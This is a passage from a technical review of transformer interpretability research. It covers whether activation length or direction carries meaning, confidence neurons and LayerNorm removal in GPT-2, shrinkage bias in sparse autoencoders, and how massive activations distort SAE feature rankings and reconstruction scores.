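Vardhan and Teja's own explanation is that a vector's length encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "the dogs run", the verb is the root, "dogs" is one step below it and "the" is two steps below. Length and depth had a correlation of 0.142 across words. With so many words, this is very unlikely to be chance, but the square of 0.142 is about 0.02, so depth accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in length, and length alone gives almost no information about a word's depth.

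Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, while rotation left it at 0.126. These results add little, because random rescaling would weaken the correlation between length and anything else, and rotation doesn't change the lengths at the point where it is applied.

Probes for part of speech also work better with direction than with length. With six categories, guessing gives 16.7 per cent. A probe given only the direction scored 81.6 per cent, one given only the length scored 29.7, and one given the full vector scored 82.3. In a separate breakdown by layer, the length probe did hardly better than guessing at layers 8 (19.7 per cent) and 12 (18.8), which are among the layers where rescaling did damage. These results don't support the explanation, but they don't refute it either, because part of speech is not the same thing as depth.

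### Tracing the damage

Vardhan and Teja used a form of activation patching to find out how each kind of change caused harm. After making a change, they restored some results from an undisturbed run. If the harm passes through attention, for instance, restoring the normal attention outputs should undo much of it.

| What they restored | Damage from rotation undone | Damage from rescaling undone |
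|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| LayerNorm outputs | 13.7% | 29.9% |

They conclude that direction works mainly through attention and length partly through LayerNorm. The second conclusion needs care because LayerNorm gives the same output for h and αh, so there is nothing to restore at the first rescaled layer. The LayerNorm output changes only after a block has added its own output to the rescaled vector, and the change is then in direction, as in the derivation above. When restoring LayerNorm outputs helps, it undoes a change of direction that the change of length caused.

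The reduction in loss was larger for rotation, despite the smaller percentage, because rotation did much more damage to begin with. Its 13.7 per cent is a reduction of about 0.49, and the 29.9 per cent for rescaling is a reduction of about 0.20.

For rotation, restoring the LayerNorm outputs recovered less than restoring attention alone. This is unexpected because the attention blocks in layers 8 to 15 take those outputs as input, so restoring them should also restore attention. One possible reason is that the MLP blocks partly correct the error when they still receive the rotated vectors. The two repairs overlap, so they cannot measure separate pathways.

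About 70 per cent of each kind of damage remains unexplained. Vardhan and Teja suggest that it passes through the MLP blocks and the residual stream. After the LayerNorm repair, every block in layers 8 to 15 received its normal input and so should have produced its normal output. If so, most of the harm from rescaling must have reached layer 16 through the residual stream itself, where rescaling had changed the balance between the rescaled content and what the blocks added.

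### Results from other models

At distance 2, rotation did 56.8 times as much harm as rescaling in the larger Pythia-1.4B, compared with 23.2 times in the smaller model. If the larger model's vectors are longer, the same distance is a smaller relative change, and small changes gave the highest ratios in the smaller model. The higher ratio may therefore not mean that direction matters more in bigger models.

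OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, had a ratio of 32.7, but restoring attention helped more after rescaling (34.4 per cent) than after rotation (27.0 per cent). In TinyLlama-1.1B, even the loss result reversed, and rescaling did about five times as much harm as rotation at distance 2.

Vardhan and Teja think the normalisation type probably caused the reversal, because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm rather than LayerNorm. But both discard scale, so this difference doesn't explain why one model would be so much more sensitive to length. TinyLlama also differs from Pythia in its training data, its MLP design and probably the typical length of its vectors. A difference in typical length could matter a great deal. Shortening a vector of length 20 by 2 removes a tenth of its length, but shortening a vector of length 1.5 by 2 multiplies it by −0.33, which reverses its direction. Testing models at the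 same distance relative to their typical vector length would be a simple check.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026), a later study, makes the RMSNorm explanation less likely. Guda tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, all of which use RMSNorm. Guda set aside the direction of the token the model was about to predict and the few directions that varied most between prompts, then changed the large remainder of the activation at an early layer. One change scrambled the remainder's entries and signs but kept its length, and the other halved its length.

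Scrambling changed the models' next-token probabilities about 60 times as much as halving did, as measured by KL divergence (2.85 against 0.047 nats). After scrambling, 6 per cent of the generated texts were identical to the originals, compared with 39 per cent after halving. Scrambling had the larger effect in all ten models.

Guda did not match the distances that the two changes moved the vector. Scrambling a long vector leaves it nearly perpendicular to its original direction, which moves it by about 1.4 times its length, while halving moves it by 0.5 times its length. If harm grew with the square of the distance, this difference would account for a factor of about eight, well short of 60. Halving the remainder also changes the direction of the whole vector, because the parts that Guda set aside kept their size and so became relatively larger. The study supports the view that direction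 matters more than length, but halving most of the vector still changed the wording of six texts in ten.

### Neurons that lower confidence

In the experiments so far, researchers set the activation lengths themselves, but some neurons change the length in normal operation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) examines a small group of these in the last MLP block, usually called entropy neurons or confidence neurons. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. In these neurons, the fixed vector is unusually long but has almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts.

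The output layer computes each token's score, or logit, from the normalised stream. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen of them hardly affect any token's logit. Confidence neurons write almost exclusively to these dimensions. Their output makes the whole vector longer, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger number, and all the logits shrink together.

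Suppose three tokens have logits 4, 2 and 0. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the top token becomes less likely. *INTRYGUE* (2026) compares the effect to raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. To halve the logits, a neuron has to double the length of the vector. Because it writes at right angles to the part that the output layer reads, it must add a vector about 1.73 times as long as the original (1² + 1.73² ≈ 2²).

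Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing a neuron's activation at its average and measuring the change in loss, first letting the normalisation's divisor vary and then holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding the divisor constant made no significant difference. For six confidence neurons, it removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. The divisor accounted for about 80 per cent of the confidence neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma.

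The neurons seem to limit the model's confidence. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the prediction is confident but wrong. This neuron also responds to repetition. When Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row, its predictions became very confident during the second copy. Holding the neuron at its average activation from the first copy reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70 per cent.

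They traced part of the signal to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Disabling one such head, by making it attend only to the first token, clearly lowered the neuron's activation. *INTRYGUE* notes that these tests covered only exact repeats and short repeated phrases, and it is unclear whether the link extends to text where a model must weigh a document against its own knowledge. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions have mostly the same confidence neurons, with very similar weights, so these neurons cannot explain why the two versions differ in confidence.

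### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If confidence neurons work through the divisor, they should stop working when it is constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm, which normally depends on the token, with a fixed average. They did this for all four sizes of GPT-2. Replacing every divisor at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model a little after each step. They also penalized differences in length between tokens' vectors at the last layer.

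The table gives each model's extra loss compared with the best version that kept LayerNorm. The Pile is a large collection of varied text, and the filtered version leaves out sequences containing certain characters that never occur in OpenWebText, the data used for the extra training.

| Model | OpenWebText | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.096 |
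| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Longer training did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model's average loss rose to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. Three samples out of 10,000 caused this, because the loss on single tokens reached the millions after certain combinations of unusual characters, such as tabs and line breaks. A loss that large requires enormous logits. A working LayerNorm would prevent them by limiting the length of the vector that the output layer reads.

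The same confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium still had long output vectors and wrote into the unread region, but fixing their activations at their averages no longer changed anything. In the original model, fixing the top three had lowered the entropy of its predictions by more than 3 per cent and changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. This strongly supports the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues proposed.

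GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original model, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of the change. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three confidence neurons in a model with LayerNorm lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

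Removing LayerNorm also shortened the first token's vector, which is usually the longest by far because of massive activations. In GPT-2 Medium, its length reached about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stayed between about 300 and 500 without it. But the share of attention heads that gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell only from 55 to 45 per cent. This fits the earlier evidence that attention sinks can occur without massive activations.

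### Is the norm a variable that the network uses?

Descriptions of confidence neurons often say that they regulate confidence through the norm. Yet doubling the entire final vector changes nothing, because the normalisation layer cancels it. Suppose the part that the output layer reads has length 1 and the unread part also has length 1. The norm is 1.41, and normalisation leaves the readable part as 0.71 of the whole. Two different additions can raise the norm to 2:

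- lengthening the unread part to 1.73 lowers the readable share to 0.50, and the model becomes less confident
- lengthening the readable part to 1.73 raises its share to 0.87, and the model becomes more confident

The norm is the same in both cases but the effects are opposite, so the norm alone does not determine the confidence. Confidence depends on the ratio between the two parts, which is determined by the vector's direction. When a neuron doubles the norm by writing into the unread region, it also turns the vector by 60 degrees, so a direction-only account can describe the effect as long as it applies to the final vector.

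Under the linear account, uncertainty can be a feature with its own direction in the unread region and a coefficient that measures how uncertain the model is. Unusually for a feature, this coefficient acts through the divisor rather than through a dot product with later weights. Because the divisor depends on the coefficient's square, a value of −1.73 would, in isolation, lower confidence as much as +1.73. The coefficient also rescales every token's logit at once, whereas an ordinary feature raises some logits and lowers others.

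Researchers often simplify their analysis by holding the divisor constant, which makes them miss this effect entirely. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error in estimates of each attention head's direct effect on the logits in GPT-2 Small. On average, the error was about half the size of the direct effect.

In the middle layers, absolute length affects the outcome because it determines how far later blocks can turn a vector. But none of these experiments meets the three-part test for a challenge to the linear account. Rescaling lowered agreement accuracy towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which looks more like disruption than a switch from one meaning to another. A better experiment would keep a token's direction but give it the natural length of a different token, then check whether the model treated it like that token. If length encodes grammatical depth, for example,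 a subject noun given the length of a more deeply embedded noun should have less influence on the verb's form.

Transformers can also learn without this effect of length. Figliolia and Millidge built a model in which the size of each update relative to the stream does not depend on the stream's current length. They first multiplied each block's output by that length, but the vectors grew exponentially and training became unstable. Their final design removes the part of each update that points along the stream and controls the size of the rest. It reached a lower loss than ordinary transformers, with the largest gains in the deepest models. The design still tracks the length as a separate number, which sets the temperature of the prediction.

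## How sparsity penalties shrink the measured strength of features

Rescaling a whole activation vector changes every feature, so it reveals little about the strength of any single one. To measure that, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but the sparsity penalty used to train standard SAEs makes their estimates too low. Findings about magnitude that use SAE coefficients therefore depend on how large this error is and whether better SAEs avoid it.

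### Where the shrinkage comes from

Suppose an activation vector with d entries contains a single feature of true strength g, and the SAE's dictionary already has exactly the right direction for it. The SAE only has to choose a coefficient a. Wright and Sharkey, who drew attention to the problem in 2024, analysed the loss

(a − g)²/d + c·a

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the d entries, and the second is the sparsity penalty with weight c. Without the penalty, the best choice would be a = g. With it, lowering a slightly below g always pays, because the squared error hardly rises at first while the penalty falls at a steady rate. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero:

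2(a − g)/d + c = 0, so a = g − cd/2

Standard SAEs don't allow negative coefficients, so a feature weaker than cd/2 gets a coefficient of zero. The coefficient of every stronger feature is cd/2 too low. In Wright and Sharkey's experiments, c was 0.002 and d was 512, so cd/2 was 0.512.

| True strength | SAE coefficient | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.49 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

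This shrinkage preserves some graded information. Strengths of 5 and 1 keep their order and still differ by 4, but their ratio changes from 5:1 to about 9:1. Strengths below the cut-off all become zero, so a researcher who sees a coefficient of zero cannot tell a faint feature from an absent one.

The penalty also changes the direction of the reconstruction, because it subtracts a fixed amount from each active feature's strength instead of multiplying by a fixed factor. The vector 3·d₁ + 1·d₂ becomes roughly 2.49·d₁ + 0.49·d₂, and its angle to d₁ falls from 18 degrees to 11. Lengthening the whole reconstruction would not restore the original angle.

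A penalty of this size would badly damage an onion code. It would turn the state (1.01, 0.1), which stores the list a, b, a, into (0.50, 0), removing b. In a network with 30 symbols, it would then be impossible to tell which symbol came second. An SAE trained this way is therefore poorly suited to finding codes that depend on scale.

The loss is 0.512 only for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to those of the other active features. By the same calculation, two active features whose directions have a cosine of 0.5 each lose about 0.34, and two with a cosine of −0.5 each lose about 1.02. Adding 0.512 back to every active coefficient would therefore not restore the true strengths.

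The formula does not depend on how often a feature occurs. A rare feature contributes to the average loss on fewer tokens, but this reduces its error term and its penalty by the same factor, so the best coefficient stays the same.

### Tests on a small language model

Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs with 2,048 dictionary directions on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m. In the first five layers, the reconstructions had on average 84 to 89 per cent of the norm of the original activations. In the last layer, the two norms were almost equal.

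Wright and Sharkey then gave each feature its own multiplier and tuned the multipliers without the sparsity penalty. They left the encoder alone, because retuning it made many more features active. The multipliers reduced the reconstruction error by 6 per cent and the perplexity gap by 16 per cent. The perplexity gap is the rise in perplexity when the model runs on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activations. When the researchers let the dictionary directions change too, the error fell by 9 per cent and the gap by 24 per cent. Most of the gap remained, so the shrinkage that could be corrected this way was only part of the SAEs' error.

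The formula predicts that weaker features need larger multipliers. A feature of strength 5 needs a multiplier of about 1.11 to recover its true value, and a feature of strength 1 needs about 2.05. The retuned SAEs followed this pattern. In layer 5, the correlation between the multiplier and the logarithm of the feature's strength was −0.71.

Frequent features also needed larger multipliers, which the formula does not predict. The multiplier's correlation with the logarithm of frequency was 0.79, and it was still 0.65 after allowing for strength. The cause can't be other features triggering rare ones by accident, because that error arises in the encoder, which Wright and Sharkey had not retuned. They had suspected that this noise might make rare features come out too weak, since it pushes a fitted coefficient towards zero. Frequent features may instead be active alongside more overlapping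 features, which would break the formula's assumption that each feature can be treated alone, but nobody has tested this.

### Separating the choice of features from their measurement

A standard SAE computes one number for each feature. The feature is active if the number is above zero, and the number's size gives the feature's strength. Only determining whether a feature is active requires a sparsity penalty, so in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) split the encoder into two parts. One part, the gate, computes a score for each feature and switches the feature on if the score is positive. The other part estimates the feature's strength, using the same encoder directions but its own scale and offset.

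The penalty applies only to the gate. Because the gate is an on/off switch, it provides no gradient for training, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the positive scores that determine whether it is on. To keep those scores informative, they also require them to give a good reconstruction when used as coefficients with a frozen copy of the decoder.

The complete encoder works like a threshold that leaves values above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, strengths of 5 and 1 stay the same, while a strength of 0.4 becomes zero. Gating can therefore restore the ratios between the features it detects, but it still removes faint instances.

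Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI removed the sparsity penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK SAEs keep the k largest coefficients for each token and set the rest to zero, so no penalty shrinks the coefficients that remain. But whether a TopK SAE records a weak feature depends on how strong the other features present are. With k = 2, the SAE drops a feature of strength 0.8 if features of strength 3 and 1 are also present, but keeps it if the only other feature has strength 3. Gao and colleagues think that using the same k for every token is probably not ideal.

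Changing the penalty's shape can also reduce shrinkage. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) replaced each coefficient a in the penalty with a^p and lowered p from 1 to 0.2 during training. The penalty pulls equally hard on strong and weak features when p is 1, but at 0.2 it pulls on a feature of strength 5 only about 28 per cent as hard as on one of strength 1. In models trained on chess and Othello, this reduced shrinkage and performed about as well as gating, with less computation. *Aligned Training* (2026) combines the method with a fix for a separate problem, mismatched encoder and decoder directions in an SAE, and finds that the two work together.

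*Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the ordinary sparsity penalty to choose features, then refits their strengths without it. Removing the penalty entirely can have a drawback, since *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding a sparsity penalty to TopK training makes dictionaries from different runs more alike.

### How to measure the bias

Wright and Sharkey compared the norms of reconstructions and originals. This can overstate the shrinkage caused by the penalty, because a reconstruction can also be too short when no dictionary direction matches the original. Suppose the original is (1, 0) and the nearest dictionary direction is 30 degrees away. The closest point to the original along that direction is cos 30°, or about 0.87, from the origin. The best reconstruction is therefore 13 per cent too short even with no penalty, and lengthening it to 1 would move it further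 from the original.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores this harmless shortening. They defined the bias ratio γ as the number that makes the average of

‖ĥ/γ − h‖²

as small as possible, where h is the original activation and ĥ its reconstruction. In other words, multiplying all the reconstructions by 1/γ brings them as close to the originals as any single factor can. Solving for γ gives

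γ = (average of ‖ĥ‖²) / (average of ĥ·h)

A γ of 1 means no bias, and a γ below 1 means shrinkage. In the example with the 30-degree angle, both averages are 0.75, so γ is 1. If an SAE records a feature of strength 5 as 4.49, in exactly the right direction, γ is 0.90.

Gated SAEs had a γ of about 1 in a single-layer language model and in Pythia-2.8B. Standard SAEs had lower values, which fell further as the penalty's weight increased. These values are better evidence of shrinkage than the norms in Pythia-70m, because imperfect directions could have caused part of the shortfall in those norms. But retuning lengthened the Pythia-70m reconstructions to between 92 and 98 per cent of the original norm in the first five layers, so the penalty had caused some of the shortfall.

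Penalizing magnitude apparently also affects which directions an SAE learns, so correcting the strengths does not repair all the damage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained standard SAE, froze its directions and learned a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the bias in the strengths but gave only a small part of the improvement that gated SAEs achieve. Most of that improvement came from better encoder and decoder directions.

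Human raters judged features without knowing which kind of SAE they came from. They rated features from gated SAEs, which measure feature strength more accurately, as slightly more interpretable, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

### Refitting the strengths

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage more directly. They held fixed the dictionary and the set of features an SAE had activated for each input, then adjusted the coefficients to minimise the reconstruction error. If the penalty had made the coefficients too low, this adjustment should raise them on average. It did so in standard SAEs trained on language models, but not in TopK SAEs. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two kinds of SAE, which is consistent with the evidence that the penalty also harms the directions.

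*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) repeated the test on a small artificial network whose true features were known. The network had only eight dimensions for 32 features, so it represented the 22 most important and dropped the other ten. Bal trained SAEs with 128 dictionary directions on the network's activations and compared two that had about four active features per input. The first was a standard SAE with the usual L1 penalty.

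| SAE | Error removed by refitting | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 64.8% | −0.05% |

Refitting raised the average strength in the standard SAE by nearly a quarter, which is clear evidence of shrinkage. The TopK result shows that an unbiased SAE can still be inaccurate. Refitting removed almost two thirds of its error without changing the average strength, so individual strengths must have been too high on some inputs and too low on others.

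For the same reason, shrinkage probably does not account for all of the 91 per cent. Each activation had only eight entries, and refitting could adjust about four coefficients separately for every input, which is enough to compensate for slightly wrong directions too. Wright and Sharkey used one multiplier per feature for all inputs. This allowed much less adjustment, which may partly explain why their multipliers removed so much less error.

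### Strength and relevance to the text

An unbiased coefficient would measure how much of a dictionary direction an activation contains, but that amount may or may not track anything meaningful, such as how relevant a concept is to the text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied this question in Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a feature's description fitted the text at about 1,000 places where the feature was active.

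For four features with simple interpretations, strong activations consistently fitted the description, while weaker ones occurred on related subjects. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. This fits the reading of a coefficient as strength of evidence or salience. However, the weakest matches may be missing because the SAE used an ordinary sparsity penalty with a weight of 5. By the formula, this penalty would reduce an isolated feature's activation by 2.5 units, on a scale where the average squared norm of the model's activation vectors equals their number of dimensions.

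The results are less favourable when the analysis starts from the text. Researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages from 0 to 10 for relevance to these features' subjects. The bridge came up too rarely to analyse, but the other three features were inactive in most of the passages rated highly relevant. For example, a passage about the growth of nerve fibres after injury got a 10 for neuroscience, but the brain-science feature was inactive on every token.

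Shrinkage could produce this pattern by setting faint activations to zero, but the team found signs of a different cause. Other features, including one active near the word "brain", responded to many of the missed passages. A subject may therefore be divided among several features, in which case no single coefficient measures the subject's relevance. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features with clear explanations that did not respond at all to new text written to match them, although the way the text began may explain three of these failures.

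In Bal's artificial network, the cause is known. Two features pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and the TopK SAE used one dictionary entry for both. Since its coefficients cannot be negative, that entry responded to one feature and never to the other. The usual measure of similarity ignores sign, so by that measure both features had been found almost perfectly. The same thing happened with a second pair, so 2 of the 22 features were matched to entries that never responded to them.

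### Do weak activations mean something else?

The drift at low strengths also occurs without an L1 penalty. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature from a TopK transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP block's output from its input. The feature activated on documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its range, but on many kinds of text unrelated to code in the lowest 30%. TopK training has no penalty on strength, so shrinkage can't be the cause.

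Quirke and colleagues worried that small variations in a transcoder's continuous feature strengths could hide uninterpretable information, so they forced every strength to be 0 or 1. The average feature became easier to interpret, but reconstructions got worse, and some features became active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. After weighting each feature by how often it was active, they found the ordinary transcoders for a small language model slightly more interpretable than the binary ones. For a larger model, binary features were more interpretable even with this weighting, though Quirke and colleagues trained only one transcoder of each kind.

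Their explanation is that the information in weak activations moved into the very frequent features. If so, activation strength carries information that the transcoder needs for a good reconstruction. They suggest mixing binary and continuous features, because only some concepts come in degrees.

Board games have many concepts of the latter kind, such as whether a knight is on a particular square. Karvonen and colleagues turned SAE features into detectors for such facts by choosing a threshold for each feature. The best threshold was typically no more than 20 per cent of the feature's maximum, so how far a coefficient rose above that level mattered little for these facts.

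Other features may have several meaningful levels. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that a full explanation of a feature must account for how strongly it responds, or show that the strength doesn't matter. In the specially trained models it studies, one unit that helps match brackets takes three values, one each for text outside any list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Under the linear account, these values can count as an intensity because they follow the depth of nesting.

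Graded information can also be read without an SAE. *From Stories to Features* (2026) varied only the dose in a message about a painkiller, from 1,000 to 9,000 milligrams, and measured the angle between the model's activation and various concept vectors. In three language models, the angle to some concept vectors changed with the dose. The paper displays only the two vectors with the largest changes for each model, so it does not show how common this is.

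### Strength and behaviour

A feature can respond strongly to a text but have little influence on the model's output. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) compared the activation strength of SAE features with their gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would change the output, and found that many strongly active features had little influence. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activations best match the input often work poorly for changing a model's text, even when they seem relevant to the intended change.

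Increasing a feature's strength does not always increase its effect, either. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) raised features by one, two and four standard deviations while models answered multiple-choice questions, and measured how far their preference between answers shifted. For the features the study selected, the shift grew at each step in 51.8 per cent of 8,256 cases. If strength had no bearing on the shift, this would happen about 17 per cent of the time. The figure for randomly chosen active features was 46.6 per cent, only slightly lower.

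*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered an AI agent with vectors for five traits, and the effect of increasing the multiplier depended on the trait. Autonomy and deference increased with the multiplier until the model's output suddenly broke down. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate multipliers made performance worse and high ones produced a new, stable pattern of behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, larger multipliers only suppressed the model's usual behaviour.

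The tool-use result is not a fair test of the idea that scaling a feature changes only its intensity, though it seems to conflict with that idea. The study altered activations far more than a natural input would. For deference, the added vector was about ten times the typical size of the activations.

### Shrinkage and the linear account

Shrinkage comes from training with an L1 penalty, so it is not evidence against the linear account, in which features add and scale. The derivation assumes that the activation contains a feature of strength g along a fixed direction, and the error still appears. Gated and TopK SAEs remove most of the bias while still reconstructing activations as weighted sums of directions.

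This shrinkage weakens some evidence that researchers might cite for the view that features are directions alone. If an SAE with an L1 penalty finds no information at small scales, the penalty may have erased it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a better estimate of strength also doesn't establish that the SAE has found the network's own features, because different dictionaries can fit the same activations. It adds that a coefficient of 1 may represent different amounts in two SAEs, so their strengths are hard to compare unless researchers convert them to the same units.

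The drift at low strengths is a more serious problem for the account because it persists without the penalty. It may come from interference by unrelated features, which would be most noticeable among weak activations. Or the network itself may use weak and strong values along one direction for different things. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could take text from Python documentation, lower the documentation feature to the level it has in unrelated text, and check whether the model treats the passage as something else or only as a weaker example of documentation.

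## How very large activations distort sparse dictionaries and their scores

TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by training without a penalty on feature strength, but nothing then determines how they divide a very large activation among features. Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this affects common measures of which features matter most and how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations.

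### One direction with most of the variance

They trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of each of ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Each SAE could use 64 features per token. For most models they trained several SAEs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and usually the order of the training data.

The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In the ten models, its share of the total variance, w, ranged from about 70 per cent in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Massive activations produce such large shares because variance averages squared distances from the mean. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the others have 0. The variance along that direction is 9,900. If all other variance adds up to 300, the direction holds 97 per cent of the total,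 even though only one token in 100 has a nonzero value along it.

PC1 is closely tied to magnitude. In Pythia-1.4B, an activation's coefficient along PC1 correlated with its norm at above 0.999. The models need this component, but it carries little information about the text. Fixing it at its overall average raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73, while fixing it at the average for each position in the text left the loss at 3.93. In GPT-2, PC1 accounted for none of the variation in how common the current token is, and the rest of the activation accounted for 94 per cent. Delisle and Tan call the variation outside PC1 "content variance".

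### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Suppose PC1 is (1, 0, 0) and an activation is (6, 0, 0). An SAE can rebuild it with a single feature along PC1 and a coefficient of 6. It can also use two partly aligned features:

5·(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5·(0.6, −0.8, 0) = (6, 0, 0)

The parts outside PC1 are 4 and −4, so they cancel. An SAE with a different seed might learn another pair:

5·(0.6, 0, 0.8) + 5·(0.6, 0, −0.8) = (6, 0, 0)

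Both reconstructions are exact and use two features, so they have the same TopK training loss. But the cosine between any feature in the first pair and any feature in the second is only 0.36, so a comparison of the two dictionaries would find no match. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct an isolated component exactly, and that the features of two such SAEs can be arbitrarily close to perpendicular.

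The cancellation also makes each feature seem important. Removing one feature from the first pair leaves (3, 4, 0), which has half the original PC1 component and 4 units of content that the activation never had. Removing both leaves none of this false content.

### Important features without a match

To rank features by importance, Delisle and Tan ran the model on the SAE's reconstructions, set one feature's coefficient to zero at a time, and measured how much the loss rose. They counted a feature as matched if another run's dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

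| Model | PC1's share of variance | All features matched | Top 50 matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 47% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66% | 40% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 63% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58% | 92% |

In the Gemma models, important features recur more often than others, as one would naively expect. PC1's share also varies within a model. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B it was only 11 per cent, and 96 per cent of the top 50 features had a match.

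The unmatched features at the top of the rankings were mostly "tiles", the paper's term for features that are partly aligned with PC1 and together reconstruct it. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1 per cent of its active features. At most 2.6 per cent of the tiles recurred in another run. Features with almost no alignment with PC1 recurred at the ordinary rate, and the few nearly parallel to it recurred every time.

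A further experiment supports the cancellation explanation. Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each top-50 feature in Qwen-2.5-7B into a part along PC1 and a remainder. When they removed these parts one feature at a time, the increases in loss summed to 5.07 for the remainders and 0.28 for the PC1 parts. When they removed the parts of all 50 features together, the loss rose by 1.98 for the remainders and 4.43 for the PC1 parts. We would expect this if the remainders largely cancel each other.

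The result depends partly on setting coefficients to zero, which may be far from their usual values. Another test instead replaced each nonzero coefficient with a nonzero value that the same feature had taken elsewhere. By this measure of importance, 83 per cent of GPT-2's top 50 features had a match, but only 28 per cent of Pythia-1.4B's did. GPT-2's massive activations occur almost entirely at the first token, where they vary little, so the replacement values were probably close to the originals and preserved the cancellation. The earlier figure for GPT-2 therefore depends heavily on the choice of intervention, but the problem in Pythia-1.4B persists.

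### Correcting the reconstruction score

Researchers usually score an SAE by the share of variance it explains. Let V be the total variance of the activations and E the SAE's average squared error, so that the unexplained share is E/V. PC1 holds wV of the variance, which leaves (1 − w)V for content. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3 per cent of their error along it, so nearly all of E concerns content. The unexplained share of the content is therefore about

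E / ((1 − w)V) = (E/V) · 1/(1 − w)

The correction factor is 1/(1 − w). In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. Its SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of total variance but left 33 per cent of content variance unexplained.

| Model | Unexplained, all variance | Unexplained, content only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% |
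| Pythia-1.4B | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The correction can change which model's SAEs score better. By the usual score, the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B leave 180 times as much unexplained as those for Qwen-2.5-7B, but they reconstruct the content better.

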